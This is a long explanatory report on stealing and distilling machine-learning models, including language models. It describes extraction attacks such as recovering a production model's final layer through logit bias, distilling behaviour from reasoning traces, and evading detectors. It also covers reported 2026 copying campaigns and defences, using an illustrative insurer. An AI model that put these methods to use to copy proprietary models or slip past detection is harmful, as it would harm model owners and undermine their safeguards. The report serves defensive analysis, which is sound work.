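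The copy can be useful for reconnaissance even though it is least faithful on the inputs a fraudster cares about. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and others in which copies that matched the original on only about 80% of inputs still produced adversarial examples that usually fooled the original.

An attacker can avoid the randomness of training by recovering the weights directly, as with the logistic regression. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, whose output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. A crease occurs where a hidden unit switches on or off, and the change in slope across it reveals that unit's weights up to their sign. The attack finds a crease for every unit, works out the signs, and then solves for the last layer algebraically. It needs raw outputs at 64-bit precision, which few owners would have a reason to return.

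### The last layer of a production language model

In 2024 a related idea worked on commercial language models. To choose each next token (a word or piece of a word), these models score every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The final layer computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a large matrix. The length of the hidden state, called the hidden width, roughly indicates the model's overall size.

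Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the fact that a model's hidden width is usually smaller than its vocabulary. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each answer would contain five scores, but every answer would be a mixture of the same two patterns. Once the attacker had two independent answers, all later ones would be combinations of those two. Real models work the same way on a larger scale. The attacker collects score lists until new ones are only combinations of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is the hidden width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, also yields the final layer, except for an unknown linear mixing of its columns.

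Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to tokens of their choice. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token, and read off how each compared with the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary rebuilt the whole list for one prompt, which is why the attack needed millions of queries:

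| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Finding the width | Recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million queries, $1 | Under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million queries, $2 | Under 40 million queries, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million queries, $200 | Not attempted; estimate $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million queries, $800 | Not attempted; estimate $8,000 |

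OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the final layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer.

The attack works only when the number of output scores exceeds the model's hidden width. It therefore fails against an insurer's model that returns a single fraud score, but it might work against a custom classifier that returns scores for thousands of categories.

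### Distillation

Attackers usually copy a large model's behaviour instead of its weights, using distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies legitimately distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum calls it adversarial distillation when an outsider does it covertly, often in breach of the terms of use.

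The procedure is much the same in both cases. The attacker gathers inputs typical of the task, sends them to the teacher, trains the student on the answers and tests it on inputs it has not seen. The attacker does not need to know how the teacher works inside, although insiders can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations.

Detailed scores make each answer more useful. A full set of scores also shows how similar the categories are, according to *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes adding noise to scores as a defence. Suppose the insurer sorted claims into three classes and returned "honest 0.55, exaggerated 0.40, staged 0.05". A student could learn from this that the claim nearly counted as exaggerated, which the label "honest" alone would not show.

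In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student language model improved much more when trained with its teacher's token scores than when trained on the teacher's text alone. Before training, the student averaged 15.6% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, and the teacher averaged 56.5%. Training on the teacher's text raised the student's average to 17.3%, while two methods that used the token scores raised it to 32.8% and 35.3%. Some of that gap probably comes from the training method, because the text-only student learned from a fixed set of answers while the other two were corrected on their own attempts.

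### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. A student model trained on these traces can imitate each step, and those steps can apply to other problems. If it is trained only on final answers, it has no indication of how to reach them.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's responses to 10,000 prompts, with both models from the same Qwen family. After training on full responses, the student scored 67.8% on a mathematics test, against 78.4% for the teacher. When Jiang removed the worked reasoning from the training data, the student scored only 31.4%, which was worse than before distillation, possibly because it had learned to skip steps. On a programming test, the student did about equally well with the reasoning (91.5%) and without it (93.9%). Jiang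 suggests that a program contains its reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the answer.

The effect also appears in models that carry out tasks on websites. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the traces cut a student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Another student, trained on a teacher with a larger thinking budget, reached only 24.4%. The paper's hypothesis is that more of this teacher's thinking was hidden, and that the summaries it wrote instead were less useful to the student.

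Companies generally hide the full traces of their reasoning models, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a prime target, but hiding them only partly protects against copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a separate model that takes a question, its answer and any published summary of the reasoning, and writes plausible steps from the question to the answer. Student models trained on these invented traces did better than those trained on the answers and summaries alone.

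### How a copy improves with more queries

When the student starts with no knowledge of the task, more answers clearly help. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of small photographs that had learned from 50,000 labelled images and was 95.75% accurate:

| Training method for the copy | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's answers only | 53.4% | 73.5% | 86.5% |
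| The same answers plus unlabelled images | 88.0% | 90.6% | 93.3% |

The second method also trains the copy on images that the attacker never sends to the original model. With 250 queries, it produced a better copy than the first method did with 4,000. The attacker in this experiment had all of the original's training images, without their labels. That is a generous assumption, but the insurer's partners are in a fairly similar position, because each has its own past claims and lacks only the verdicts.

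Recent results for language models look quite different. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, copied a Llama model with 70 billion weights into one with 8 billion. They measured accuracy on six general tests, and fidelity as the similarity between the two models' answers to open questions. For four copying methods, the results at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries were:

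| Copying method | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Train directly on the answers | 60.7, 61.1, 60.5 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 |
| Learn to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's own | 60.9, 61.1, 61.4 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 |
| Keep only the final answer from each response | 61.7, 61.1, 56.3 | 0.34, 0.07, −0.01 |
| Generate new questions and follow-ups | 59.9, 59.1, 57.7 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |

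Increasing the number of queries a hundredfold improved accuracy slightly for one method, left another unchanged and made the other two worse. Fidelity fell sharply for three of the four methods. In the student trained directly on 10,000 answers, 46% of four-word sequences were repeats, up from 12%. The methods again ranked differently on accuracy and fidelity. At 1,000 queries, keeping only the final answers gave nearly the best accuracy but the worst fidelity, because the student no longer learned how the teacher phrased its responses.

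The student may have had little to gain on these tests, because it was a capable general model before the first query and 80% of the questions were ordinary chat requests. The experiment therefore does not show that 100 queries are enough to copy a language model. It provides less evidence about a narrow skill that the student lacked, which is what the owner of a custom model usually has to protect. The number of queries is still a poor guide to the quality of a copy unless the owner also knows what the student could do beforehand and how the attacker trained it.

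### When copying costs less than training afresh

An attacker has a large advantage because someone else has already trained the teacher, the model being copied. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) compares distillation with ordinary training for the same amount of computing. If a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student up to a certain computing budget, which grows with the size of the student. Above that budget, ordinary training is better. If the teacher also has to be trained, and for only one student, ordinary training is better from the start.

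Evidence also suggests that small, specialised models do better when they learn from a teacher model. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) compared distillation with standard fine-tuning on three code-analysis tasks. Distillation consistently performed better across eight student designs, even when the student had little in common with the teacher. An outsider would probably gain less, because some of the strongest methods used the teacher's internal features, which an API doesn't normally return.

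Query fees are rarely the obstacle. Jiang puts the cost of copying a language model's capabilities at tens of dollars for a few thousand queries, and even the 108,200 queries for a small neural network would have cost about $54 at Google's 2016 price. Time may matter more to an attacker who wants to stay within normal traffic. At the 1,500 queries a month that the insurer's average partner sends (illustration), the copies described above would take this long:

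| Model copied | What the interface returns | Queries | Quality of the copy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Probabilities | 41 | Same label on all tested inputs | 1 day |
| Logistic regression | Labels | 827 | Over 99% agreement | 17 days |
| Decision tree with 26 end points | Labels and confidence values | 1,150 | Exact | 23 days |
| Image classifier | Probabilities | 4,000 | 93.3% accurate (original 95.75%) | Under 3 months |
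| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% agreement | Under 4 months |
| Small neural network | Labels | 108,200 | 99.2% agreement | 6 years |

These are small models by current standards, and the attackers could mostly choose their inputs freely. A partner restricted to genuine claims would learn less from each query.

Copying a model saves the most money when its training labels were expensive. Suppose the insurer's training data contained 5,000 verdicts, each costing $200 of an investigator's time. The verdicts would account for $1 million of the $2 million spent on the model. The average partner receives 5,000 scores in a little over three months of normal business, and can train a copy on those instead. The scores are worse than verdicts because they include the model's mistakes, but the partner has already paid for them.

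Copying a model gains little when good labels are free. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked an image classifier trained on a billion private photographs, using about 130,000 queries. The original was 84.2% accurate and their best copy 64.5%, while the same design trained on free public labels reached 62.5%. Copying an open model that has been lightly fine-tuned on public data also gains little, since a competitor could repeat the fine-tuning without sending any queries. A copy of the insurer's model would also go out of date as fraudsters changed their methods, so a partner who relied on one would have to keep collecting scores.

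## What have the large copying campaigns of 2024 to 2026 shown?

Tramèr and colleagues copied models in their own accounts, and Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission. Since 2025, AI companies have also reported copying on a far larger scale by outsiders who had no permission. The reports concern American language models, and in most of them the companies accuse Chinese developers.

### Sixteen million exchanges, 24,000 accounts

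One detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which appeared on 23 February. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude language models, accused three Chinese AI developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
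|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but 670 is less than half of what the insurer's average partner sends in a month (illustration). If the insurer capped each partner at 3,000 queries a month, twice the average, an account with 670 exchanges would stay well below the cap. Lowering the cap to 670 would cut off the average partner after about two weeks.

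The average hides large differences, because Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts and must therefore have sent at least 3,400 exchanges through each, on average. Daily rates are available for some later campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
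| Moonshot forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi replaying its users' sessions through Claude | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

The insurer's average partner sends about 50 queries a day, so any limit high enough for this partner's normal use would miss the accounts in the first two rows, though it would catch Alibaba's. A limit on single accounts is still worth having because it forces a copier to obtain more accounts, but it can't be the only check.

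Anthropic found the February campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. A prompt that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst looked harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

### Where the accounts come from

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a market of resellers has developed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how these "transfer stations" pass their customers' requests to American models through accounts that the customers don't own. One seller of access to Claude has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another operator lists the cost of bans among its ordinary expenses.

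Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Resellers also split the evidence of copying between companies. A model's developer sees the prompts that reach its own API, but may not know who wrote them. Many models are also available through cloud platforms, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's developer. If a copier spreads requests over several routes, each company sees only part of the evidence.

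Some resellers store the conversations that pass through them and sell them as training data, so the buyers don't have to query the model themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI has described a campaign that was spread even more thinly. Its target was the models' hidden reasoning traces. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives this timeline:

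| Date | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| 1 July | First low-level activity, which then grew gradually |
| 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users |
| 28 July | 15,000 suspicious users; OpenAI "fully disrupted" the operation |

On the two busy days, the average user sent four prompts, and no service could set a limit that low. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators manipulated the model through ordinary requests and did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the bug the operators had exploited.

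### The US government's advisory

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call copying the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

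The agencies recommend three immediate actions to American AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. Signs include new accounts that run at maximum usage immediately and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected copiers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Share what they find with other model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers, because a campaign may be visible only when they combine their records.

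Anthropic's September report accuses seven companies. It shares five with the agencies, counting Z.AI under its Chinese name, Zhipu, but has Xiaomi and SenseTime in place of StepFun. Its figures cover different periods, so the totals are misleading until they are converted to daily rates:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
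| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek had about half as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but more than three times as many per day. Some exchanges produced no material for a copy. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software.

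### What the attributions rest on

| Account | Basis given | Left unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations | The metadata and the accounts |
| Anthropic, September | A description of each operation, with counts and periods | The records behind the counts |
| OpenAI, September | Dates and numbers of users and prompts | Any technical evidence that links the activity to Moonshot |
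| US agencies, September | Companies, periods, copied models and skills | The logs or intelligence behind the claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot |

The February case against MiniMax is the most persuasive. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers through metadata, and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check either link without the metadata.

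OpenAI's published attribution is much weaker. The company links people working for Moonshot to a "core cluster" of the activity but isn't sure the rest is related. It told Johnson it would not share more "for security reasons".

Shared accounts make all such attributions harder. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a count for one company depends on how well the investigator separated a reseller's customers. The reports also aren't fully independent of one another. Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with the authorities in February, and the agencies may have relied on them. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it cites the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. These are reasons for caution about which company sent which requests, but not for doubting that large-scale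 copying took place, since two competing companies have separately reported it.

The copiers' gains are far less certain. CNAS argues that well-run companies would not pay for copying that didn't work. It also says that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of this, it says, would exceed by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated were used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model. But the three companies did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. At the same average length, that is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 data. CNAS concedes that measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

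### Dates that don't fit

The agencies' list of copied models contains errors that anyone can check. The agencies allege that DeepSeek copied a dozen models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of that period.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Released | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
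| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI release, though OpenAI has sold models with similar names. DeepSeek issued updated versions of V3 and R1 in March and May 2025, so the agencies may have meant those as well. That would explain why the list includes Claude 3.7 and perhaps the Gemini previews, but GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong.

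MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say the company copied Gemini 3 Pro, among others, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Only a later version of M2 could have benefited. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so Moonshot did not need a fraudulent account to use it.

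The most prominent claim is that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of this kind of theft in July. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the exchange. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3 came out. That is still very little time to train a whole new model, though a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training. The dates therefore make the claim doubtful without ruling it out.

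Anthropic's report is harder to reconcile with the claim. The company says the campaigns it attributed to specific labs targeted its Opus models, and only one case of copying involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. In the attempt on Fable that it describes, Zhipu gave up. The agencies may have other evidence, but they haven't published it.

### What the accused say

None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

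AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the report on those talks and a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Many researchers had described the practice openly. In November 2024, for example, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper on training an Alibaba model with 10,750 examples derived from answers by OpenAI's o1. People hiding a theft don't usually publish their method. American developers also distil models, and Anthropic accepts that the technique is legitimate and common.

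Critics also saw some irony in the complaint. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had used for training.

The defence is convincing for distillation as a technique but doesn't address the complaint about access. Anthropic describes false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, and the openness of a university paper has no bearing on those. Sources also disagree about how much copying explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

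### Is unauthorised distillation illegal?

Copyright gives a model's owner little protection against copying. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that copyright protects original expression by a human author, a requirement a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training on them doesn't infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Copyright also doesn't cover methods or functional processes, and copiers want to reproduce the model's behaviour. US officials who speak of stolen intellectual property therefore need some other legal basis.

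OpenAI and Anthropic both use contracts to restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. But a contract is most useful against a customer the owner can identify and sue, and much less useful against someone using a false name in another country.

Criminal law may apply to how a copier gained access. According to CNAS, using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under US law, and selling them may be a crime in many countries. Enforcement is difficult even when the case is clear. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

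Congress has not yet changed the law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 22 April 2026. The bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter this kind of copying by foreign "entities of concern". *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging its passage in mid-November.

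The executive branch has promised to help companies but has taken little binding action. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the executive branch had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Listing a developer might not stop the copying anyway. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answers from an API as a controlled export.

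### What carries over to a small custom model

Someone copying the insurer's model (illustration) wouldn't need a campaign as large as Alibaba's, or the networks of false accounts used to reach that volume, because one partner can send enough queries to copy a small model in a few months of normal business. A campaign of that size would also be impossible to miss, since Alibaba's busiest day produced as many queries as all 2,000 of the insurer's partners send in a month.

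The campaigns are also not evidence of how often anyone copies a model like the insurer's, because they involve rich companies that wanted some of the most capable models in the world. The insurer's commercial director could not use them to show that the yearly risk of copying is above 7.5%, the break-even point for a control against it.

Some of the signs that exposed the campaigns would also be less useful to the insurer. Anthropic noticed thousands of prompts built on one template, but every claim the insurer receives has the same format. Shared payment details and synchronised timing would still be suspicious, because separate firms have no reason to have either.

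The insurer has a large advantage because it knows its customers. A copier would have to pose as one of the partners or use a partner's key. Using a stolen key is realistic, since Anthropic describes criminals who did so for about three weeks. At the average partner's rate, three weeks would yield about 1,050 answers, more than the 827 queries needed to copy a logistic regression from labels alone.

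A contract is also more useful when the insurer knows its customers. A partner with a valid key commits no fraud by sending claims, and copyright is unlikely to protect a score, so the contract may be the insurer's main legal protection. It should forbid training a model on the scores and cover anyone who stores them for a partner. If 100 partners used the same claims software and its supplier kept their records, the supplier would collect 1.8 million claims a year, each with its score. It could train a copy on them or sell them to someone who would, and the insurer would see only ordinary traffic in its logs.

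## Can copying be detected, blocked or proved?

Some copying leaves no trace in the logs, but many copiers send queries that differ from normal use. An owner can look for those queries as they arrive, make the model's answers less useful as training data, or test a suspect model later for signs of copying.

### Distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues published an early detector, PRADA, in 2019. At the time, many attacks on image classifiers made new queries by slightly altering old ones. For each new query from an account, PRADA records the distance to the closest earlier query that the model put in the same class. With natural images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistical test to check how well an account's distances fit such a curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

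For example, an account that sent the insurer fifty versions of one claim would produce 49 very short distances and some longer ones from its other business, which would look nothing like a bell curve. But a copier who knows about the test can add ordinary claims until the distances look natural, or switch accounts before the detector has enough distances to test.

### Comparing traffic with its own past

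Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, make no assumption about bell curves. They compare a whole window of traffic with the owner's past traffic. An encoder, itself a small language model, turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A formula then gives each pair of queries a similarity between 0 and 1. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

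MMD² = average similarity within past traffic + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another. If the new window contains the same kind of queries, their average similarity to one another and to past queries is also 0.60, and the score is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. A copier's queries might be more similar to one another (0.80) and less similar to past queries (0.55). The score is then 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.30.

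The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing random batches of past traffic with one another and using the score that 95% of those comparisons fall below. The owner therefore needs no examples of attacks, which few owners have.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries were medical questions, prompts in the style of a reading-comprehension test, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included chat requests, news stories and film reviews. Each window held 1,500 queries, and in some windows the copier's queries made up only a small share. The researchers also adapted older detectors to the same data:

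| Detector | False alarms | Caught at 5% copying | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis (distance of each query from the centre of normal traffic) | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT (pairs of near-identical queries) | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one normal window in seven, and a detector that flags more windows of every kind will catch more attacks. PRADA's poor results here are weak evidence of how well it works on images, its original use.

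The 0.3% false-alarm rate is lower than expected, since a threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5% false alarms. This is probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 batches of past traffic but sets the threshold from single comparisons, which vary more. The figure is also a best case, because the normal test queries came from the same datasets as the past traffic. Real traffic drifts, and the detector could not distinguish a change caused by a hailstorm from one caused by copying.

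In the insurer illustration, the average partner sends 1,500 queries a month, which fills one detection window. A copier who needs only 827 queries would finish before the first window was full. A patient copier could hide 75 copying queries a month among 1,425 ordinary claims, which is the 5% case, and take 11 months. The detector would have several chances to catch this copier, but its misses probably aren't random, so a copier missed in one month may well be missed in the next. Liu and colleagues found Wikipedia-based attacks hardest to spot when they made up a small share of queries, because the text resembled ordinary input.

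The insurer would also have to run the test on each partner separately, because two average partners account for only 0.1% of its total traffic, far below the smallest share in the experiment. If the copying is spread across a network of false accounts, as in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, each account may send too little traffic to fill a window. The owner would then have to group related accounts before testing each group as one.

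An October 2026 benchmark led by Shuze Liu, who also led the work on the detector, exposed a more basic limit. It tested ten defences against several ways of copying a language model. MMD and SEAT recognised a copier who generated new questions and follow-ups from templates, but they could barely distinguish normal traffic from a copier who drew queries from a fixed pool of ordinary questions. These detectors find unusual querying, and copying is only one cause of that. A partner that had just begun to insure boats might set off the alarm, while one using its own car claims to train a copy would not.

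### Twenty false alarms for two copiers

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when copiers are rare. Suppose 2 of the insurer's 2,000 partners are copying the model, and a detector catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts (illustration). It will flag 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 copiers on average, and 0.01 × 1,998 = 20 honest partners. Only 1.9 of about 21.9 flags are right, or 8.7%. The same calculation for two of the detectors above gives:

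| Detection rate and false alarm rate | Copiers flagged | Honest partners flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 1% | 1.9 | 20 | 8.7% |
| 100% and 0.3% (MMD, undiluted copying) | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 77.8% and 7.3% (PRADA, undiluted copying) | 1.6 | 146 | 1.1% |

How often a detector's flags are right depends as much on the number of copiers as on the detector's quality. With 20 copiers instead of 2, the first detector's flags would be right 49% of the time, and with none, every flag would be wrong. No survey has established how common copying is, so the insurer can't know in advance which case applies.

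If the insurer repeated the test every month and the errors were independent, 11% of honest partners, or about 227 firms, would come under suspicion at least once a year. In practice the errors would probably cluster on firms with unusual business, which might be flagged every month.

A second, unrelated sign of copying helps a great deal. Before any alarm, the odds that a given partner is a copier are 1 to 999. The first flag is 95 times as common among copiers as among honest partners, so it raises the odds to 95 to 999. If the second sign is ten times as common among copiers, the odds become 950 to 999, or nearly even. Queries about claims that nobody ever files are a good candidate for the insurer's second sign, because an honest partner mostly asks about claims it has to settle, while a copier exploring the model will invent some. This sign does not help against a copier who uses real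 claims.

### Coarser answers and query limits

An owner who can't identify copiers can return less detail to every user by rounding the model's confidence scores or giving only labels. Tramèr and colleagues showed that these measures slow copying but don't stop it. They also make the model's output less informative for honest users.

Suppose the insurer replaced its scores with "low", "medium" and "high", and a tenth of claims were rated high. The average partner would get 150 high-risk claims a month. If its investigators had time for only 20, they couldn't tell from the labels which 20 to pick. The insurer could solve this by also sending each partner a ranked list of its 20 most suspicious claims. The partner would then know which claims to investigate, and a copier would see a precise ranking of 20 claims instead of precise scores for 1,500.

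Query limits restrict how many answers a copier can collect, but a limit that allows honest use also leaves room to copy a small model slowly. Tying the limit to business volume would make more sense. If a partner that settles 1,500 claims a month could send at most 1,800 queries, it would have 300 to spare for corrections and resubmissions. A partner trying to copy the model with invented claims would have to fit them into those 300 or use up queries it needs for real claims.

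### Altered answers

Some defences alter the content of the answers. Jiang's DistillGuard experiments tested nine of these. One removed the worked reasoning from a teacher model's responses. Three had another model paraphrase the responses, with increasing freedom. Three had the teacher write plausible solutions that reached a wrong answer, and substituted these for 5%, 15% or 30% of the responses. Two cut responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

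Jiang measured each defence by dividing the test score of a student model trained on altered responses by the score of one trained on unaltered responses. A ratio of 1 means no protection. Across nine defences and three tests, only removing the reasoning gave substantial protection, and only in mathematics, where the ratio was 0.46. The other 26 ratios lay between 0.93 and 1.03. The student trained on the most freely paraphrased responses scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly above the 67.8% of the student trained on unaltered responses. Wrong answers mainly affected conversation. With 30% wrong answers, the student's conversation rating fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, while its programming score rose.

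The student model was already capable, so some of these results may mean that it had little to learn rather than that the defence failed. They are still discouraging, because Jiang's copier used the simplest possible method, sending each question once and training on whatever came back. A more careful copier could ask each question several times and discard answers that disagreed.

Wrong answers directly harm honest users. Jiang measures this harm as the percentage by which the defence reduces the teacher's test score, so a drop from 80% to 72% would count as 10%. If the insurer falsified even 5% of its scores, partners would receive 150,000 false scores a month (illustration). As a result, they would investigate some honest customers and pay some fraudsters.

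The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 suggests altering answers only for suspected copiers, which avoids most of this harm if the suspicions are usually right. With the detector in the first row of the table above, the insurer would send false scores to 20 honest firms to mislead two copiers. This defence is much better suited to an AI company that has traced a pool of accounts to one reseller.

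### Sampling that spoils training

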